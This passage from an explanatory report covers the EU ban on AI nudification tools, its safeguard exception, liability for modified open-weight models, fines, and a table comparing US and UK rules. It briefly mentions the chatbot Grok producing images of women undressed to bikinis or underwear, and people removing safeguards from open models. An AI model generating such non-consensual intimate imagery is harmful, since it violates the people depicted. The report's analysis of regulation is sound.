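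The EU ban allows general-purpose image generators, such as photo editors, if they have adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Without this exception, the ban could have covered almost any capable image generator. It still covers chatbots that digitally undress people on request, as well as dedicated undressing sites.

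The same logic applies to open-weight models. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who deliberately modifies one, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding the original developers liable for every misuse would stifle open research and favour the largest companies. The compromise seems fair, though many people who modify such models are anonymous.

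A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table compares the ban with the American and British rules.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it forbids or requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal ban | Anyone who publishes NCII | Forbids knowingly publishing it | In force 19 May 2025 |
| US takedown duty | Platforms for users' posts, and sites that regularly host NCII | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | In force 19 May 2026 |
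| UK creation offence | The person who makes the picture | Forbids making intimate deepfakes of adults without consent | In force 6 February 2026 |
| UK tool offence | Makers and suppliers of tools | Forbids making or supplying nudification tools | Passed 29 April 2026 |
| UK hash matching | Services with a medium or high risk | Checks for known pictures, or another effective measure | In force 30 September 2026 |
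| EU ban | Providers and users of AI systems | Forbids systems that make NCII or CSAM, unless a provider has adequate safeguards | In force 2 December 2026 |

The meaning of "adequate" is unsettled. The European Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027. None of the filters in the tests described earlier caught everything, so a regulator will have to decide which test to use and how much failure to accept.

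The wording may also leave out much of what people made with Grok. Many of the images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and it's unclear whether these count as showing "intimate parts". A provider could read the ban as permitting such edits unless the final guidelines rule that out.

Köver doubts that the ban can reach obscure online operators. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and the Commission's AI Office coordinates them. Germany's authority is the Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new staff posts for all its AI Act work, including the nudification ban. A fine of 7 per cent of turnover is a serious threat to a large company with offices in Europe, but an authority cannot collect it from an anonymous operator abroad. The authority would probably depend on search engines, hosting companies and payment firms to cut the operator off.

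A separate duty to mark synthetic content took full effect on the same day. Providers whose generators were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must now mark the output as AI-made in a form that software can read. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to Jarovsky.

The ban is too new for any data on its effects, but it allows a better natural experiment than the one in 2025 because it applies in some countries and not in others. Researchers already have traffic estimates for the busiest undressing sites from before the ban, so they could compare the change in visits from EU countries with the change elsewhere. This would control for improvements in generators and passing trends, which affect visitors everywhere. Britain would make a poor comparison because its own rules changed in the same year. The comparison would also overstate the fall in EU visits because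 some Europeans would hide their location, making their visits appear to come from outside the EU.
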